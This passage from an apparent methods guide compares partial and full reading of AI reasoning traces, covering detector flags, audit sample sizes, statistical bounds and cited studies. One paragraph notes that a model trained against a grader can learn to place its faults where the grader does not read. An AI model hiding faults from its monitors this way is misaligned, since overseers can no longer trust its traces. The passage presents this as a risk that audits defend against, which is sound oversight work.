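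Graders can be shown the selected steps with or without the detector's verdict, and they might do better without its explanation of what is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with help from a model. Showing them only the model's search results and the evidence it had found raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the model's judgement was right and did not lower it when the judgement was wrong. No other form of help in the study did both. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that showing a model's two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17 points when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. The three-way experiment could test whether graders do better without the detector's explanation by giving it to only half of the partial readers.

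### Continuing to read some traces in full

A successful experiment shows that partial reading worked on the traces tested. To find out whether it keeps working, someone has to read a random sample of all new traces in full. Sampling only flagged traces would never reveal a fault in a trace that the detector had passed.

Suppose auditors read 300 random traces and find no faults that partial reading had missed. If 1% of all traces contained such a fault, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 95% upper bound on the share of traces with a missed fault is therefore about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of traces gives approximately the same bound. Thirty traces with no missed faults give a weaker bound of about 10%.

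The 1% is a share of *all* traces. If only 2% of traces are faulty, partial reading could miss a quarter of the faults, or 0.5% of all traces, and still have about a 22% chance of passing the audit. The audit also counts only the faults that full readers notice. If they notice 75% of faults, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.3%. Adding known faults to the sample helps measure that rate.

Auditors should not see the flags or the partial reader's verdict before giving their own. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), reviewers could see the automatic labels on 90 traces, and for 67 they confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question separately. Agreement reached this way is poor evidence that the labels are right.

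The bound holds only while new traces resemble the sample. A new model, a different kind of task or a change to the detector requires a new count. Regular small samples help to catch unannounced changes. If the share of traces with a missed fault rose to 5%, a weekly sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one. At 1%, the chance would be only about 39%, so finding none in one week is little reassurance.

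Training a model against a grader can teach it to put its faults in text that the grader doesn't read. Partial readers would then find fewer faults and might conclude that the model had improved. Auditors can check whether it has by reading randomly chosen traces in full, because a real improvement would reduce faults throughout the trace. They should keep doing this even after a long run of clean results, and the developer should keep their verdicts out of training so that the model doesn't learn to evade them too.

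Reviewing some unflagged cases also makes the process less dependent on the detector. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of US food-assistance payments. When people reviewed only the cases flagged by an AI system, lowering its detection rate from 100% to 60% reduced the number of jurisdictions that met the target from 21 to 17. When ordinary review could also find errors in unflagged cases, the number fell only from 27 to 25. The simulation uses assumed error and correction rates, so it illustrates the principle but doesn't show how large the effect would be for reasoning traces.

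### When to allow it

Partial reading is reasonable when the question is whether a solution is correct, its faults usually lie in particular steps, and the comparison found an acceptable loss for both right-answer and wrong-answer traces. The new traces should come from the same model and kind of task as the tested ones, and a missed fault should do little harm or be easy to correct later. There also need to be enough traces to justify the testing. Experts took 27 minutes to read each agent run in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and at that rate a 300-trace audit would take 135 hours. Someone with only 200 traces should read them all, which would take 90 hours.

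Partial reading is a poor choice when the fault may not be in any one step. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), only 32.9% of a model's failed solutions to mathematical word problems contained a false equation that a checker could locate. In the rest, every equation was true. The most common causes of these failures were a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question solved correctly. A grader could catch many of them by comparing the plan with the question, but probably not by reading only a flagged calculation. The same problem arises when a bias acts through many small choices.

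Reading the full trace is also the safer default when graders are judging conduct, when developers have trained the model against the detector, and when a single missed fault could do serious harm. In the last case, an upper bound of 1% on the share of traces with a missed fault may still be too high. For a developer who grades 10,000 traces a month, that could mean up to 100 such traces.
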